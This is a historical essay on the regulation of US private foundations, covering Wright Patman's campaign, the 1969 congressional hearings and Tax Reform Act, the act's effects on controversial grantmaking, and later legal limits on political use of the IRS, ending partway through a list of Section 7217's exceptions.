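Patman worried most about donors keeping control of wealth they had given to foundations, a legal practice that advisers openly recommended. In 1960 Business Week said the real motive behind most private foundations was "keeping control of wealth (even while the wealth itself is given away)". The tax lawyer Thomas Troyer quotes the article at length in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000).

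Suppose a man owned a company and expected a large estate tax at his death. Each year he gave some of the company's stock to a foundation he had set up. Each gift earned him an income tax deduction and reduced his taxable estate. He ran the foundation, so he still voted the shares, and when he died his family took over and voted them. The foundation owed no tax on dividends, but the company had little reason to pay any, and a foundation with no income had no duty to give anything away. If the company paid no dividends, the government lost the tax and charity received nothing.

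A donor could also trade with his own foundation. A 1950 law allowed him to borrow from it if the interest was "reasonable" and the security "adequate", and the only penalty for breaking the rule was revocation of the foundation's tax exemption, which the IRS rarely used. Some foundations operated in ways close to fraud. Fishman describes how James Rand Jr., of the office-equipment maker Remington Rand, allegedly sold his Connecticut house to his medical research foundation for more than $230,000. He kept living there while the foundation paid his household bills and his servants. It also spent nearly $160,000 on a laboratory in Florida that grew vegetables for Rand and his friends.

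Patman argued that ordinary families paid for foundations' tax exemptions. "The cream is slipping out of our tax system", he said in 1964, leaving the "skim milk incomes" to carry the burden. He wanted a moratorium on new exemptions, a 3 per cent limit on a foundation's share of any company, and a rule that every foundation close after 25 years.

Patman claimed more than his evidence supported. Some of his figures were wrong, he never showed how common the abuses were, and he blamed foundations for a fall in the stock market in 1962. His reports carried a committee's name but expressed only his own opinions. In *Comment on the Patman Report* (1963), Krasnowiecki and Brodsky called the proposed 25-year limit "much too sweeping", but thought it worth considering if it made foundations sell their controlling stakes in companies instead of closing. They also noted that the IRS had already responded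 to Patman by auditing more exempt organisations and asking them for more information.

### The Treasury's 1965 report

The Rockefeller Archive Center credits Patman with badgering the Treasury into doing its own study. In Troyer's account, the pressure came from the Senate Finance Committee. In January 1964, Treasury officials asked the committee to repeal a tax break for very large donors. The senators wanted to talk about foundations instead, and the officials promised a study so that a major tax bill could move again. Troyer joined the Treasury that August and helped draft the report. He recalls that the first draft thanked Patman warmly, but the chief of the congressional tax staff warned that mentioning Patman would ruin the proposals' chances. The drafters reduced the acknowledgment to a footnote in tiny type. Patman may still have helped make the senators curious about foundations,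 but the tax committees disliked him too much to follow him openly.

The Treasury Department (1965) surveyed about 1,300 foundations, including all those with assets of $10 million or more. It found that most foundations operated without tax abuse but a minority had "serious faults".

| Patman's complaint | The Treasury's view | What the Treasury proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Donors trade with their own foundations | Agreed, for a minority; the 1950 rules were too vague to enforce | Ban nearly all such dealings |
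| Foundations hoard income | Agreed, in particular cases | Pay out all income, or about 3 to 3.5 per cent of assets if that is more |
| Families use foundations to control companies | Agreed | Own less than 20 per cent of any unrelated business; delay the deduction while the donor keeps control |
| Foundations own too much of the economy | Disagreed: since 1950 their wealth had grown little faster than that of other large owners of shares | Nothing |
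| Foundations should close after 25 years | Disagreed | After 25 years, limit the donor's side to a quarter of the board |

The strongest evidence concerned foundations' ownership of companies. In the survey, 109 foundations owned a fifth or more of at least one company, and 40 owned a company outright. One foundation controlled 26 corporations, including a big-city newspaper, several banks and three large hotels. Troyer reports that the 109 foundations had 213 such holdings, about half of which paid the foundation nothing that year. More than 70 per cent of the holdings paid nothing where the foundation owned at least half of the company and could presumably have insisted on a dividend. These figures are hard to explain if the foundations held the stock to benefit charity.

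The Treasury did not object to controversial grants. It praised foundations for being able to "dissent from prevailing attitudes" and cited disputed areas of social science as an example of work in which government should play only a limited part. It did not address when education becomes propaganda, saying that existing law already dealt with the question.

Patman and Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee attacked the report as too lenient. Congress then did nothing about it for four years.

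### The grants that angered Congress

Patman's reports dealt mainly with money and did not make the Ford Foundation politically cautious. They threatened family stockholdings and tax breaks, so a board that feared him had more reason to sell shares than to cancel a civil rights grant. Patman did sometimes look at politics. After the 1964 election he examined the conservative American Enterprise Institute so closely that some observers thought he was trying to intimidate it, according to Capital Research Center's *Tax Reform 1969*. Even so, Ford made its most provocative grants six years into his inquiries.

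McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966 and moved it further into civil rights. In July 1967 Ford gave $175,000 to the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group, for work in Cleveland, where there had been riots in the Black neighbourhood of Hough the year before. Ford's annual report, quoted in Philanthropy Daily, lists a voter registration drive alongside training in education, jobs and police relations. That November Carl Stokes narrowly won election as the city's first Black mayor, and many people thought the drive had made the difference. Registration drives do not necessarily favour one candidate, but most of the new voters in this one could be expected to support Stokes, because it took place in Black neighbourhoods shortly before the election.

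The Ford Foundation also paid for the Southern Regional Council to register Black voters in the South. Southerners chaired many congressional committees because repeated re-election had given them seniority, and the new voters threatened it.

From 1967 the Ford Foundation supported an experiment that gave residents of Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a mostly Black part of Brooklyn, more control over eight schools. Community groups organised the removal of about twenty unionised teachers, and in 1968 the teachers' union struck across New York City. Antisemitic pamphlets made the dispute worse, and a long alliance between Black and Jewish New Yorkers broke down. Members of Congress later complained that Ford's grantees had tried to sway a decision that belonged to the city government, and that some had managed their funds carelessly.

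The smallest of the disputed grants did Ford the most harm. After Senator Robert Kennedy's assassination in June 1968, Ford gave about $131,000 to former members of his staff for travel and study. Fishman and the Rockefeller Archive Center count eight recipients, for an average of about $16,000 each, while the Capital Research Center counts six. Ford said it had long helped people move from public to private life, and in its press release it promised "up to a year of leisure and freedom from immediate financial concerns". Ford could point to a public purpose for its civil rights grants more easily than for a year of leisure for a politician's aides.

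These grants gave Patman's long-standing complaint about lost tax a political side, because it now supported Wormser's older complaint that taxpayers had no say in what they were subsidising. At the top income tax rate of 70 per cent, a donor who could deduct a gift of $100,000 saved up to $70,000 in tax. Foundation leaders did little to ease these concerns. Alan Pifer, the president of the Carnegie Corporation, wrote in his 1968 annual report that no American institution had greater freedom than a foundation, and that foundations should use it to help bring about reforms "however controversial these may be" (the Capital Research Center quotes him at length). Pifer meant to remind foundations of their responsibilities, but a suspicious congressman could take his words as proof that they answered to nobody.

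### The February 1969 hearings

In January 1969 Joseph Barr, the outgoing Treasury secretary, told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax for 1967, including 21 with incomes above $1 million. The public was furious. The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, quickly scheduled hearings on tax reform and made foundations the first topic. On 13 February, five days before the hearings opened, the New York Times reported the grants to Kennedy's aides.

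Patman was the first witness. He proposed a 20 per cent tax on foundations' gross income and again asked for a 3 per cent limit on their stake in any company. He was still angriest about families that used foundations to keep control of businesses, but he also criticized the Kennedy and Cleveland grants and asked, "Are the giant foundations on the road to becoming political machines?" To win over his audience, he complained that the Rockefeller Foundation had spent $1.6 million in India and nothing in Arkansas, the home state of the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, and mocked the Mellon family's Bollingen Foundation for paying for research on medieval tombstones in Bosnia.

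On the second day, John Rooney, a Brooklyn Democrat, told the committee that a rich businessman named Frederick Richmond had run against him in a primary. Richmond would visit churches, synagogues and community groups and announce grants to them from his own foundation. The Ford Foundation was not involved. Rooney had won, but he warned the committee members that the same thing would probably happen in their districts.

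Bundy testified on the third day. John Byrnes of Wisconsin, the committee's senior Republican, asked how the Kennedy grants fitted Ford's charitable purposes. Bundy called them educational, and Byrnes replied that they looked more like severance pay. On Cleveland, Bundy said that Ford had never examined how a registration drive might affect any candidate's election, but few members believed him. Martha Griffiths of Michigan doubted that the Fords had set up the foundation for charity at all. She thought they had wanted to avoid tax and keep control of the motor company.

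Bundy was cleverer than most of his questioners and did not hide that he knew it. One member said afterwards that he had arrived friendly to foundations and left thinking they would "have to be brought down a peg". Bundy later admitted that he had been tired and concluded that the most important thing with congressmen was to be good-humoured.

John D. Rockefeller III was polite, but his testimony did as much damage. He was defending the unlimited deduction, a tax break that the Treasury had wanted to repeal in 1964. It was available to people whose taxes and gifts had together taken more than 90 per cent of their income for about a decade. He mentioned that he had qualified since 1961 and so owed no income tax, though he chose to pay between 5 and 10 per cent anyway. Because he had given the money away, this was not the kind of tax avoidance that Patman described, but the committee was offended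 that a Rockefeller could choose which public purposes to support while other taxpayers had to pay the government and accept its choices.

Troyer, who was also a witness, thinks historians make too much of Bundy's manner. He remembers one foundation witness after another refusing to admit that anything was seriously wrong, or saying that the IRS only needed to enforce existing law. The members had heard about the Treasury's findings and grew more hostile each time. Troyer and a former Treasury colleague, who explained the 1965 proposals, got a warm reception.

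Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court in May after the public learned that a financier's family foundation had agreed to pay him $20,000 a year for life. The public also learned that Justice William O. Douglas had been taking $12,000 a year from a casino owner's foundation. On 27 May the committee produced a bill far harsher than foundations had expected.

### Why Congress acted

Kai Bird, Bundy's biographer, wrote that Congress "proceeded to punish Bundy" through the law that President Nixon signed that December. The historian Stanley Katz described the law as a backlash against Ford's openly political grantmaking. While the bill was still before the Senate, Whitney Young, who led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, told the Finance Committee that Black Americans believed the bill's purpose was "as much to intimidate as to legislate". He added that the rules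 were changing just as Black groups had learned how to win foundation money.

Troyer considers this largely a myth. President Truman asked Congress to deal with the same financial abuses in January 1950, and that year the House passed a bill that would have banned most dealings between donors and their foundations and taxed undistributed investment income. The Senate weakened it. In 1964 Congress increased the deduction for gifts to other charities but not for gifts to foundations. Troyer believes that the abuses would almost certainly have led to a law eventually, and that a later one would probably have been harsher. He discloses that he had a stake in the argument because he had worked on the Treasury's proposals, but the bills and votes can be checked without relying on his memory.

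The Treasury finished its 1965 report a year before Bundy went to Ford, so the report is a fair test of the two explanations. It contained the core of the law's financial rules, on self-dealing, payout and ownership of companies, but not the law's limits on political spending and on grants to individuals, or its tax on foundations' investment income. Troyer himself traces most of the limits on grants to Ford's conduct, and he attributes the tax largely to the committee's distrust of foundations. Congress therefore had a long-standing case for the financial rules, while the restrictions on grants were mainly a reaction to what members heard in 1969.

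If a law would have come anyway, as Troyer claims, the four years in which the Treasury's proposals went nowhere still need explaining. By his own account the abuses hardly changed between 1965 and 1969. The public mood about tax did change, and Barr's figures would have given Congress a reason to act even if Ford had never made a grant in Cleveland. On the first page of its May report, the Ways and Means Committee called it "intolerable" that 154 people with large incomes had paid no income tax. Without Bundy, Congress would probably still have passed the financial rules that year, but probably not the limits on grants, at least in the form they took.

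The limits on grants were not all retaliation either. Any Congress would have wanted to stop a candidate from giving out his own foundation's money, and the Kennedy awards looked like a favour to political friends. The motives for restricting voter registration grants are harder to judge. The 1954 ban on campaigning already covered Ford, and Ford had endorsed nobody. Members could reasonably worry that a foundation might pick a city with a close race and register only one side's likely supporters. But some members also had seats to protect from new Black voters, and a rule against such drives would most hurt the groups that registered those voters. Fishman thinks that most of the law grew out of older concerns, but he concludes that the hearings made it far more restrictive than it would have been in a calmer period.

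The Senate's rejection of a time limit on foundations' tax benefits suggests that Congress did not mainly want revenge. Gore pressed for Patman's 25-year limit, and the Finance Committee compromised on ending each foundation's tax benefits after 40 years. Walter Mondale of Minnesota led the defence of foundations in the floor debate, and on 5 December 1969 the full Senate voted the limit down by 69 to 15.

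It is hard to name a grant that Patman's inquiries or the hearings had stopped by then. The Bollingen Foundation became inactive in 1968, the year before Patman ridiculed its tombstones. Young told the senators there was already "some evidence" that foundations would retreat to "absolutely noncontroversial things", but he gave no example in the testimony Fishman quotes. He was predicting what foundations would do once they had read the new rules.

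## The Tax Reform Act of 1969 and what foundations funded afterwards

President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on 30 December 1969. Until then the government's main penalty had been to revoke a foundation's tax exemption, which the IRS rarely did. The act added penalty taxes for particular offences. A foundation first pays a modest percentage of the sum involved, then usually a much larger one if it fails to correct the offence. These taxes made small offences worth punishing and honest mistakes far less expensive. At today's rates, revocation would cost a foundation earning 5 per cent on $1 billion nearly $10 million a year in extra tax. A $200,000 grant that broke the rules would initially cost the same foundation a one-time tax of $40,000. The IRS can still revoke an exemption in serious cases.

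Most of the act is still in force. Congress has since eased several of the rules, although in 2006 it doubled the first-stage penalties.

| Rule | As enacted in 1969 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on investment income | 4% | 1.39% |
| Self-dealing | Ban on nearly all deals with insiders; first penalty 5% of the sum, paid by the insider | Same ban; 10% |
| Minimum payout | All income, or 6% of assets if that is more (phased in by 1975); first penalty 15% of the shortfall | 5% of assets; 30% |
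| Excess business holdings | Foundation and insiders together may own 20% of a company; first penalty 5% of the excess | Same basic limit, with more exceptions; 10% |
| Risky investments | First penalty 5% of the sum | 10% |
| Taxable expenditures | First penalty 10% of the sum | 20% |

### The financial rules

Foundations owe the tax on investment income regardless of their conduct, so it is not a penalty. The House had voted for a rate of 7.5 per cent. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* recounts that the House's tax committee called the tax "in part a user fee" for supervising foundations, but the proceeds went into the general budget. In 1972 the tax raised $56 million, while the IRS spent $12.9 million on auditing foundations, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Private Foundations* (1973), the record of a hearing on how the act was working. Congress halved the rate in 1978 and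 adopted today's flat rate in 2019. A 2025 proposal to raise it for the largest foundations failed. The tax leaves less money for all grants, but it gives foundations no reason to prefer safe grants to controversial ones.

The self-dealing rule bans sales, loans, leases and most other transactions between a foundation and its insiders, meaning its managers, its major donors, their families and companies they control. A foundation may still pay insiders reasonable salaries, but the ban on other transactions usually applies even when the terms favour the foundation. In *The regulation of American foundations*, the Yale law professor John Simon recounts that the Rockefeller Foundation had to move out of Rockefeller Center, at a reported cost of $2 million, even though it had been paying a normal commercial rent.

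Congress adopted the payout rule in response to the complaint that foundations hoarded tax-free income. It lowered the 6 per cent minimum to 5 per cent in 1976, and in 1981 it stopped requiring foundations to pay out all their income. Clotfelter (1985), in *Foundations*, cites a sample of 326 large foundations whose average payout rose from 4.2 per cent of assets in 1968 to 6.6 per cent in 1973. Falling share prices could account for part of that rise, because the same grants make up a larger percentage of a smaller endowment.

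The limit on business holdings was the hardest on families who wanted to put a company into a foundation. Many existing foundations got long transition periods, but a new one had five years to sell any holdings above the limit. John Holt Myers, a lawyer for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, told senators in 1973 that some foundations would find no buyer, since few people want a minority stake in someone else's family firm. Congress later let the IRS grant five more years for unusually large or complicated gifts. Since 2018, a foundation has also been able to wholly own an independently run company that gives all its profits to charity.

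The rule on risky investments penalises a foundation that endangers its charitable work by speculating. It exempts investments made mainly for a charitable purpose, such as a cheap loan to a low-income housing project. Simon, a critic of much of the act, thinks this exemption helped a new kind of philanthropy spread.

### Taxable expenditures

The rules on taxable expenditures matter most for controversial grantmaking, because they govern what a foundation may support. They cover lobbying, elections, grants to individuals, grants to organisations that are not public charities, and any spending for a non-charitable purpose.

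Foundations may not pay to influence legislation, whether by approaching lawmakers about a bill or by urging the public to do so. Public charities have more freedom, and in 1976 Congress let them choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending but kept the ban for foundations. In May 1969 the House Ways and Means Committee had tentatively proposed a much wider ban, on anything intended to influence a decision of "any governmental body", which would have covered agencies and school boards. The committee dropped the idea, and foundations can still pay for lawsuits and for comments on proposed regulations.

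The 1969 act backed the 1954 ban on campaigning with a penalty tax on foundations that spend money to influence a particular election, and it extended the tax to voter registration drives. Capital Research Center's *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* quotes the exception for registration drives. A foundation may fund registration by a charity whose work is nonpartisan, takes place in five or more states and is not confined to one election period. The charity must also spend at least 85 per cent of its income directly on its charitable work and get no more than a quarter of its support from any one exempt organisation. The foundation may not reserve its money for a particular state or election.

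These conditions rule out a drive like the one in Cleveland, but they also exclude a strictly neutral neighbourhood group because it works in only one place. The Senate Finance Committee voted to ban all foundation support for voter registration, then reversed itself at the last moment. Simon helped negotiate the compromise.

A foundation that gives individuals money for travel or study must choose recipients objectively and without discrimination, using a procedure the IRS has approved in advance. Congress had in mind Ford's awards to Robert Kennedy's aides, but the rule covers ordinary fellowships too. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation* counts this requirement among the act's most far-reaching reforms.

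A foundation that supports an organisation other than a public charity must generally exercise "expenditure responsibility". It must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement on how the recipient will use the money, collect reports from the recipient and pass the details to the IRS. These requirements are reasonable for a large grant, but supervising a grant of a few thousand dollars can cost more than the money it protects.

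### A registration drive in one city

Suppose a foundation gives a local charity $175,000 in 2026, the sum Ford gave in Cleveland, solely to register voters in one city before a mayoral election. The drive is nonpartisan, but it does not qualify for the exception because it covers only one city and one election.

| Who pays | Rate in 2026 | Tax in 2026 | Tax under the 1969 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
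| The foundation, at first | 20% | $35,000 | $17,500 |
| Managers who knowingly approved the grant | 5%, up to $10,000 | $8,750 | $4,375 |
| The foundation, if it does not correct the grant | 100% | $175,000 | $175,000 |
| Managers who refuse to agree to a correction | 50%, up to $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

To correct the grant, the foundation must recover what money it can and take any other steps the IRS requires, such as withholding later instalments. If it does so in time, it owes at most $35,000, which the IRS can waive if the mistake had a reasonable cause. If it refuses, it owes $210,000 on top of the grant.

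The taxes on managers are small, but managers must pay them personally. A manager owes the first tax only for approving a grant knowing that it was a taxable expenditure, and relying on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion that the grant is lawful normally protects the manager. Trustees therefore have a personal reason to ask a lawyer about any doubtful grant. The lawyer has little to gain from approving it, because lawyers aren't blamed for grants that foundations don't make.

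### What stayed lawful

The foundation in the example could legally have supported registration by giving to a national charity that met the exception. It could also have given a local public charity general support, meaning money for the charity's work as a whole. If the charity then decided on its own to run a nonpartisan drive, the foundation would owe no tax, as long as the two had no written or spoken understanding that the grant would pay for the drive.

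A foundation may also give general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided it does not earmark the money for lobbying. Under regulations issued in 1990, a foundation's grant to a particular project may not exceed the part of the project's budget that is for other activities. If a project has a budget of $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying, a foundation may give up to $180,000.

Foundations may also pay for nonpartisan analysis of questions before a legislature. The analysis may still take a side if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, but it may not directly tell them to contact their representatives about a bill. A foundation may give technical advice to a committee that asks for it in writing, and may lobby to defend its own existence, powers and tax status. Foundations therefore had plenty of lawful ways to try to change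 public policy after 1969, but they needed to know the limits.

### The forty-year limit

The most threatening proposal of 1969, in the version that reached the full Senate, would have limited a foundation's tax benefits to forty years. It is often described as a limit on a foundation's life, but a foundation could have carried on after that if it paid tax. Foundations had few supporters in the Senate at first. They began to coordinate their lobbying and collect evidence of what their grants had achieved, and John D. Rockefeller III set up a private commission to propose milder measures. Eventually, 69 senators voted against the limit.

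Alan Pifer, the Carnegie Corporation's president, later called the plan "a kind of dagger aimed at the very heart of the foundation field", in an interview that the Capital Research Center quotes. He thought even a distant deadline would have marked foundations as institutions the country could not trust. Troyer, who had helped write the Treasury's 1965 report, saw the vote as proof that Congress valued foundations even when it was angriest at them. When Troyer wrote in 2000, Congress had not seriously considered such a limit again.

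### Fewer new foundations

One tax scholar wrote in 1970 that there were strong doubts about the private foundation's "ability to reproduce". Simon, who also headed a small foundation, gave the senators early figures on closures in 1973. The IRS had announced the closure of 11 private foundations in May 1968 and 74 in May 1973. He estimated that the yearly rate of closures had at least doubled since the act and might have risen more than sixfold. Much of the closed foundations' money stayed in charity. Twenty community foundations, which are public charities that pool gifts for a town or region, had taken over more than $60 million in assets from 91 closing foundations.

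The number of new foundations also fell. Simon later reported that 1,858 of the foundations that were reasonably large in 1995 dated from the 1950s, 1,670 from the 1960s, 983 from the 1970s and 3,082 from the 1980s. Having less time to grow cannot explain the dip in the 1970s, because foundations from the 1980s had even less.

Clotfelter concludes that the data cannot show how much of the dip the act caused. He points out that the decline began before 1969. Congress had already denied foundations a more generous tax deduction in 1964, and years of hostile reports may have put donors off before the act passed. The collapse that some people predicted did not happen, since foundations' total assets grew by about a fifth after inflation between 1962 and 1979.

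The act gave donors strong reasons not to give to foundations. It limited foundations' business holdings and reduced the tax deduction for giving them property that had risen in value, such as shares in a growing company. About 80 per cent of the foundations with more than $10 million in 1969 had received such property, controlling stakes in companies, or both. One Washington lawyer told Simon that in a single year he had created five churches and schools just to receive shares that a foundation could no longer hold. Congress later restored the full deduction for shares traded on a stock exchange, which may explain some of the recovery in the 1980s.

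A shortage of new foundations could hurt controversial applicants even if no existing foundation became more timid. Simon told the senators that only about 350 foundations had more than $10 million, and that just a handful of those worked in any one field. An applicant with an unusual idea might have nobody left to ask after one or two refusals.

### The 1973 review

An outline of testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1969) predicted that the limits on grants would allow "only the most bland kinds of activities". In October 1973, Robert Goheen, chairman of the Council on Foundations, the field's main association, told the committee's new subcommittee on foundations that the doomsayers had been wrong. As proof, he cited 367 recent grants, worth nearly $25 million, in the five states that the subcommittee's members represented. The recipients included programmes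 against racism, but also the Girl Scouts, hospitals, museums and public television. The list shows that foundations were still giving, but it was made to please five senators, so it is weak evidence of whether they were still taking risks.

Vance Hartke, the Indiana Democrat who was presiding, asked Goheen what foundations should do about "acid, abortion, and amnesty", three of the most divisive subjects of the time. Goheen replied that they should "not advocate solutions" but should support serious investigation. He added that the studies they paid for could include published conclusions. His first answer was still more cautious than the law required, since a foundation could pay for work that argued for a position if it presented the facts fairly. He may have been describing what foundations actually did, or just trying to reassure Congress.

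Howard Dressner, the Ford Foundation's general counsel, gave the most useful evidence about grants. Ford still made awards to individuals and supported organisations that were not public charities, because it could afford the lawyers and accountants. Since the act, it had also spent millions of dollars on research into drug abuse, crime, the environment and arms control. Smaller foundations found the paperwork harder. Dressner understood that some had cut back their grants to individuals and a few had stopped them. Others had ruled out every organisation that required expenditure responsibility, or delayed grants until the IRS had classified the applicant, which could take a long time.

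Dressner also hoped that foundations would not avoid public issues "in the mistaken impression" that the law barred such work, or "in the interest of playing it safe". A lawyer can correct a mistaken impression, but explaining the law will not reassure a foundation that already understands it and is still afraid. He named no foundation that had avoided public issues for either reason.

Wadsworth's *Private Foundations and the Tax Reform Act of 1969* likewise reports, using figures collected by the Council on Foundations, that foundations had "sharply reduced" their grants to organisations that were not public charities. An earlier survey of foundations, in John Labovitz's *The Impact of the Private Foundation Provisions of the Tax Reform Act* (1974), covered only the act's first effects, when lawyers were still working out what the rules meant. Clotfelter reads the survey's results as showing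 that expenditure responsibility led some foundations to avoid controversial or unusual groups.

### Money for social movements

Foundations kept funding social change in the 1970s. In a 1986 article, *Channeling Black Insurgency*, the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundation money for the Black movement mostly followed protest instead of starting it. The money went mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff, such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which worked through the courts. Grassroots groups that relied on their members and protest got much less. On this account, foundations shaped the movement by strengthening some parts of it more than others, even if no funder told a group to change its views.

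Foundations had shown that preference long before the 1969 act. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Philanthropy and the Risk of Funder Containment of Black-Led Movements* describes a case from the 1920s, traced by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis, in which funders helped to move the NAACP away from its campaign against lynching and towards education, a safer subject. In the early 1960s Ford paid for community projects in several poor urban areas. HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) cites scholars who found that public and private funders scaled back their commitment to grassroots action once residents demanded resources and power, and funded more mainstream approaches instead. The historian Karen Ferguson argues that even Ford's support for Black Power groups was an attempt to tame them. If she is right, the grants that angered Congress in 1969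 were less radical than Congress believed.

The act probably strengthened the preference for established organisations even among trustees who did not fear Congress, because these organisations were easier to fund. An established organisation with many donors already counted as a public charity and could produce accounts. A new group with one or two backers often could not, so a grant to it meant extra work for the foundation. Simon notes that some foundations refused all such grants even though they had ample staff, which shut out some of the "newly-established, fragile charities" that needed them most.

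But organisations new to the IRS were not necessarily radical. Some that lost money under this rule were research institutes with few donors, while the Congress of Racial Equality, a militant group, qualified as a public charity. The fall in grants to organisations that were not public charities is therefore good evidence that the rules changed what foundations funded, but weaker evidence that foundations turned against controversial causes.

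### How much was fear

Historians have often said that the act cowed foundations for years. Stanley Katz, who saw it as a backlash against the Ford Foundation, argued that foundations afterwards avoided "taking strong positions on matters of political contention". The Capital Research Center, a conservative group critical of large liberal foundations, thinks the hearings were "little more than a speed bump". Its main counterexample is the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which in the early 1970s began to pay for controversial lawsuits that moved tens of thousands of mentally ill people out of institutions. But one foundation's grants cannot show what thousands of others did, and the act had not restricted funding for lawsuits.

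People who ran foundations at the time remembered some caution but thought it had passed. Pifer said in 1998 that he thought the act had, "for a while", caused a "wave of caution". McGeorge Bundy wrote in his last report as Ford's president that the real danger had been "timid trustees" who would misread the law and avoid controversy, according to another article from the Capital Research Center. He believed this had happened less than many people feared, and not at all at Ford, though he was judging his own record. In the same report he admitted that Ford had taken "greater pains" since 1969 not to look arrogant.

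The Rockefeller Foundation's view of the act softened. In 1969 its president, George Harrar, complained that the law did "essentially nothing" to help foundations do their work better and made that work more difficult. In its own history, published in 2013, the foundation says the act helped to restore Congress's confidence that private wealth would serve charitable purposes. The act could have made foundations more respectable and also, as Katz claims, less daring.

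Some of the changes were direct results of the rules, not chilling effects. A foundation that stopped paying for voter registration in a single city was obeying the law, and one that gave up fellowships because it could not afford the required procedure was responding to a cost Congress had imposed. Expenses did rise in the sample of 326 large foundations, from 7 per cent of income in 1968 to 12.2 per cent in 1973.

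Over-cautious legal advice probably explains some of the rest. Wadsworth, who ran the Cleveland Foundation, thought the law was less restrictive than some interpretations of it, and he mainly blamed people who already opposed innovative work. A trustee who had never liked a programme could now cite the lawyers' concerns. The penalties suggest that foundations stayed well within the legal limits. IRS spending on foundation audits rose from $2.1 million in 1969 to $12.3 million in 1973, yet between 1970 and January 1974 the agency assessed only $9,000 for taxable expenditures, out of $469,000 in penalties of all kinds. At the 10 per cent rate, $9,000 corresponds to about $90,000 of forbidden spending, at a time when foundations were giving more than $2 billion a year. The low figure could reflect good compliance, avoidance of anything near the limit, or violations that auditors missed.

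Fear of Congress is the hardest effect to find evidence of. The clearest sign would be a foundation that dropped a lawful grant to an ordinary public charity, where the act added no paperwork and the lawyers saw no risk. Pifer recalled a wave of caution, which suggests that such cases existed, but he named none. By the mid-1980s, at least, some foundation staff no longer feared even the actual rules. Simon attended a meeting in a large American city where programme officers boasted of getting round the limits on funding voter registration. They had given a local church money with no formal conditions, on the clear understanding that it would turn out voters for a candidate they liked. He objected that this was illegal and unwise, and noticed no response.

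## Legal limits on political use of the tax agency, 1970 to 2024

Congress restricted foundations in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 but took much longer to limit politicians' use of the IRS. It did so only after administrations of both parties had used the agency against their opponents.

In November 1961 a reporter asked President Kennedy about large donations to right-wing extremist groups. Kennedy said the groups could take any position they liked if they obeyed the tax laws, and that he was sure the IRS checked. The next day a senior IRS official asked for a list of groups to examine, and a colleague named 18, partly from articles in Time and Newsweek. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a Senate report on the intelligence agencies, found no sign that anyone had suspected these groups of breaking tax law.

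The IRS later added left-wing groups, mainly to avoid accusations of bias. The list grew to 24 names, 19 of them right-wing. IRS staff recommended revoking 15 exemptions, all but one held by right-wing groups, and the agency's lawyers approved four. In 1966 and 1967, seven groups lost their exemptions, six of them on the right.

### The Special Service Staff and Nixon's list

In the summer of 1969, while Congress was working on the Tax Reform Act, the IRS set up a secret unit called the Special Service Staff. Members of Congress and White House aides had complained that the agency was too easy on activists. The unit took its names mostly from the FBI and the Justice Department and collected files on about 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations. The organisations included the Ford Foundation, about fifty branches of the National Urban League and, as a senator pointed out at a Church Committee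 hearing, the Conservative Book Club. The staff also opened files on prominent citizens from one Justice Department list, not knowing that they were listed because they might help to calm a riot.

The unit could not order audits. It referred cases to local IRS offices, and its founders expected those offices to reject the weak ones, but they rarely did. One referral concerned the Meiklejohn Civil Liberties Library in San Francisco, which indexed legal materials for civil liberties lawyers. The referral relied largely on claims that people connected with the library had Communist ties. The auditor told Senate investigators that such a claim was not enough to justify an audit, but he did one anyway and found nothing that threatened the library's exemption. In four years the unit's work produced a little over $600,000 in extra tax, $501,000 of it from four cases.

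A new commissioner, Donald Alexander, abolished the unit in 1973. Time's *Stealth and Taxes* dates the abolition to three days after the magazine revealed the unit's activities. The unit is a poor explanation for any caution at the Ford Foundation in those years, because the foundation would not have reacted to a secret file it didn't know about. The small groups that were audited did know about the audits, which could have made them more cautious.

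President Nixon's White House also made direct requests of the IRS. In September 1972 Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of 575 people, most of them supporters of Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern, or wealthy backers of liberal causes. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in his safe. Feinsilber (1973), in *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure*, reported that congressional staff found no harassing audits of the people on the list. The IRS had audited them about twice as often as other people with similar incomes, but the investigators attributed this to unusual deductions.

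The House Judiciary Committee nevertheless included the attempt in its 1974 articles of impeachment. According to the text printed in Time, the committee accused Nixon of trying to have audits "initiated or conducted in a discriminatory manner". The attempt had failed because two officials ignored the list. Neither reported it to the Justice Department, and a less stubborn commissioner could have started the audits.

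### Section 7217

Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, but it did not ban White House requests to audit particular taxpayers until 1998. By then Republicans suspected the Clinton administration of using the IRS against conservative charities. Congressional tax staff investigated for three years, finishing after the ban became law, and found "no credible evidence" that the agency had chosen charities for their views, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Didn't Treat Conservative Groups Unfairly, Report Says*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 105-364* justified the ban on the grounds that even the perception of political influence damaged people's trust in the tax system.

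Section 7217 of the tax code bars the president, the vice president, the staff of both offices and most Cabinet-level officials from asking the IRS, directly or through somebody else, to start or stop an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, and faces the same penalties for failing to do so.

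The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 7217* (2023) lists three exceptions, all for written requests:

- An official may forward a request from the taxpayer. This lets the White House pass on a letter from a citizen who is stuck in a dispute with the IRS.
- An official may ask for tax information by the route that the confidentiality law allows.
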